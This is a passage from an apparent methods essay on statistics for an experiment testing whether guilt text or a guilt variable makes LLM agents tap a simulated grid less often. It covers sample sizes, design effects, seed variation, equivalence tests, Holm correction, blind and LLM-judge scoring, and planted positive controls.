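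Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two language models. For two conditions with independent runs, it reduces to

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2(36+36)}{5^2} \approx 22.6$$

Here δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect, set at 5 taps per run, and each σ is the standard deviation between runs in one condition, set at 6. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5. The team needs 23 runs per condition, or 24 with the slightly stricter t-test. Detecting a difference of 2.5 would take 91 runs per condition.

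A standard deviation of 6 is realistic, but the value can vary widely. With Qwen2.5-72B and low resources, Mohammadi and Yavari report 6.46 for agents with the guilt rule in the prompt and 1.85 for agents with the guilt system. With those two values, the team would need only 15 runs. But an estimate from ten runs is rough, and the true standard deviation could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times as large. Because the spread differs so much between conditions, the team should use Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume equal spreads. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend it as the default in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*.

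Mohammadi and Yavari report that each simulation with GPT-4o costs $0.15. At that price, 23 runs of each of the six conditions that need no new training would cost about $21.

### 1,196 decisions are not 1,196 observations

Twenty-three runs contain 1,196 decisions, and it is tempting to treat each of them as an observation. But decisions in the same run influence one another. If one agent taps early, the others may copy it. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

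$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 51 \times 0.1 = 6.1$$

where m is the number of decisions per run and ρ is the correlation between decisions within a run. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,196 decisions are worth about 196 independent ones. An analysis that ignored this would make the standard error too small by a factor of √6.1, or about 2.5. Its nominal 5% test would then give a false positive about 43% of the time.

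Mohammadi and Yavari's results suggest that 0.1 is a reasonable guess for the correlation between decisions in the same run. If decisions were independent, the number of taps per run would have a variance of 52p(1 − p), where p is the share of decisions that are taps. Qwen's agents with the guilt rule averaged 5.7 taps with medium resources, so the variance would be 5.1. The reported standard deviation of 7.87 gives a variance of 61.9, about 12 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.22. The same calculation for low resources gives about 0.05.

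Dependence between decisions can also reduce the variation between runs. Under the guilt system with memory, Qwen's agents tapped an average of 3.9 times per run with a standard deviation of only 0.32, far less than independent decisions would produce. Almost every run had about one tap per agent, so treating the decisions as independent would overstate the uncertainty.

Language-model tests have the same problem when several questions concern one passage. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for comparing models, points out that the same mistake arises when a model answers each question several times.

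The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number, its total taps. To answer questions about individual decisions, such as whether the guilt text works better when the battery is low, the team can fit a mixed model, which accounts for variation both between and within runs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends such models for tests made up of many questions and recommends that evaluators disclose the assumptions behind them.

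### The number of trained agents

More runs cannot make up for too few trained agents. Two agents trained in the same way can behave differently if their training used different random seeds, the numbers that determine training's random choices. If the team trains one agent with guilt text and one without, a thousand runs of each will measure the difference between those two agents precisely, but that difference could come from the seeds rather than the text.

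Miller's formula applies here too, with trained agents in place of questions and runs in place of repeated answers. For each agent, the team measures how much the guilt text lowers the number of taps. Suppose this effect has a standard deviation of 4 between seeds, and each agent has K runs with the text and K without. The number of agents needed for each kind of training is

$$S = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2\,(4^2 + 72/K)}{5^2}$$

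The team needs 18 agents trained with guilt text and 18 without if K = 6, or 12 of each if K = 24. More runs cannot bring the number below 11 of each, because they don't reduce the variation between seeds. These figures are slightly too low, since the normal approximation is less accurate for such small groups.

Whether seeds also matter in the first six conditions depends on the claim. Repeated runs of one finished agent are enough if the team claims only that this agent depends on its guilt variable, but to claim that this kind of training produces such agents, the team needs several agents in every condition. NIST makes a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Each agent trained with guilt text can go through all six conditions, so the team can compare conditions within each agent and remove differences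 in how often the agents tap in general.

### Showing that a control changed nothing

Many entries in the table predict that a condition will make no difference. For example, the wording and tone explanations both predict that agents will tap as rarely with replayed text as with the intact system. A non-significant result does not establish this. Suppose the team has only eight runs of each condition, and agents make an average of 4 more taps per run with replayed text, with a standard error of 3. The difference is not significant (p is about 0.18), but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 10, so the replay could have made no difference or added ten taps per run.

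Tomek and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for this purpose. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference she would still regard as negligible. She then runs two one-sided tests, one of whether the true difference could be as large as the upper margin and one of whether it could be as low as the lower margin. If she can reject both at the 5% level, she concludes that any difference is negligible. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins.

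The margin should come from the claim. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves the force of a muscle. If acidity were the cause, the muscle's pH would have to fall by about 0.3, so they suggest a margin of 0.1. If the pH changes by less than that, acidity can't be the main explanation. Similarly, if removing the guilt variable appeared to add about 15 taps in earlier runs, the team could set a margin of 5 taps for the replay. A difference within that margin would mean that coupling accounts for less than a third of the restraint.

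An experimenter can also take the margin from earlier research. *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures*, a study of the brain's response to heartbeats, used 0.19 standard deviations, the low end of the lowest confidence interval among previously published effects. In the guilt experiment, that would be 1.1 taps, and confirming equivalence would take about 475 runs per condition.

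With a margin of 5 taps, 25 runs per condition give an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when there is no difference. The 23 runs from the earlier calculation give about 76%. With 200 runs per condition, the team might find that replayed text adds 1.5 taps. That difference would be statistically significant but well within the margin, and far too small to explain a drop of 15 taps.

The team has to set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose one just wide enough for the interval it had already found. Lakens (2017) also recommends this in *Equivalence Tests*.

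### Rules fixed in advance

Other choices belong in a written plan too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) asks evaluators to define precisely, in advance, what they are measuring. Its guidance mainly covers capability tests, but a study of restraint leaves at least as much room for interpretation. For instance, the team has to decide whether an attempt to tap the grid from the wrong room counts as a tap.

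Like Wu and Xiao, the team should also state in advance what each result would mean. It could adopt these rules for the first six rows:

- The guilt variable matters if the 95% interval for the taps added by removing it lies entirely above 10. Otherwise, the team makes no claim about why it works.
- A condition has "few" taps if the 90% interval for its difference from the intact system lies within ±5. It has "many" if the 90% interval for its difference from the system without the variable lies within ±5. Any other result is unresolved.
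- An explanation survives only if every row matches its column.

The 10-tap requirement ensures that no condition can be within 5 taps of both reference conditions. These rules would leave a result halfway between them unresolved, and such a result may well occur, because tone and coupling could each contribute. The plan should also set the number of runs in advance, because a team that keeps adding runs until the result looks right will eventually find a difference by chance.

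Requiring every row to match limits false positives without a correction for multiple tests. If an explanation is wrong about at least one row, that row has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing its equivalence test, however many other rows pass. But the requirement also makes a correct explanation harder to confirm. Four of the first six rows need an equivalence test. If each has an 80% chance of passing, and we treat the tests as independent, all four will pass only about 41% of the time. About 37 runs per condition would raise the chance of all four passing to 80%.

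Reporting differences between individual conditions requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Seven conditions form 21 pairs, and 21 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 66% of the time. Holm's procedure is a common correction. The researcher orders the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. If six comparisons give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.2, five are below 0.05, but only the first three remain significant after correction, because the fourth, 0.03, exceeds 0.05/3. The *evalci* package applies the correction to every comparison, not just to those that a researcher chooses to report.

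In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested several methods of this kind in simulations of small AI evaluations. He warns against using the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, on fewer than 100 items. In one example with 20 test items and eight prompts, at least one of the 28 corrected bootstrap intervals missed the true difference about 90% of the time. His advice on intervals is for paired data, so it doesn't directly apply to separate runs.

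### Scoring without knowing the condition

A program can count taps, but a person has to judge whether an agent apologised sincerely or planned to sin now and atone later. A scorer who expects guilt to improve behaviour may see more remorse in the intact condition. The team should therefore remove the guilt sentences from the transcripts and shuffle the transcripts before anyone scores them. Agents may still echo the removed sentences, for example by mentioning cortisol, so the team should also ask the scorers to guess which condition each transcript came from. If they guess better than chance, the scoring isn't fully blind.

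Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve this problem, because its scores can agree with people's on most transcripts and still favour one condition. Arawjo describes a simulated case in which the judge was biased towards long answers. It rated a shorter, plainer writing style 0.08 points lower than the original, although the new style was really 1.5 points better. Its agreement with a human scorer was still high (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect). In his simulations with numerical ratings, the risk of a false positive was often greatest when agreement was "almost perfect".

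Arawjo therefore recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human scores to correct the judge. In its simplest form, the corrected average for a condition is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

where f is the judge's score, y is the human score, N is the number of transcripts and n is the number that people also scored. The second term estimates the judge's average error. In the simulated case, 15 human scores per condition, made without knowledge of the condition, changed the estimate from −0.08 to +1.43. Arawjo advises at least 30 per condition, and they must not include any transcripts that the team used to improve the judge's instructions.

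### A behaviour whose source is known

The team also needs a positive control, which tests whether the experiment gives the right answer for a behaviour whose source is already known. For instance, the team could take the original model and add a hidden program that cancels some of its taps for three turns after a guilt sentence, but only if the sentence followed the agent's own tap. The results should match the coupling column. In a second version, the program would cancel taps whenever a guilt sentence was visible, and the results should match the tone column. Whoever analyses the data should not know which version is which.

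The planted effect should be about as large as the claimed one. A program that cancelled every tap would be easy to detect, so detecting it would be little evidence that the experiment could detect a drop of 15. A weaker version that lowered taps by 5 would test whether the team has enough runs.

Wu and Xiao used something similar. The design of their game led them to expect that messages would carry the sender's own state and that the networks would remember it. Finding both gave them more reason to trust their methods when they looked for self-monitoring, which they had not predicted. Arawjo ran his complete software package 717,600 times on simulated data with known answers, because methods that work separately can fail in combination.

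The training condition needs its own positive control. The team could train one group of agents with a reward that penalises tapping after a guilt sentence, and a second group in the same simulation without the sentence or the penalty. Training would certainly be a source of the first group's response to guilt text. If the text lowered taps just as much in the second group, the original model must already have responded to it that strongly. To find out whether the training condition can detect a learned response, the team would then have to train in a response that the model lacks, such as tapping less after a meaningless code word.
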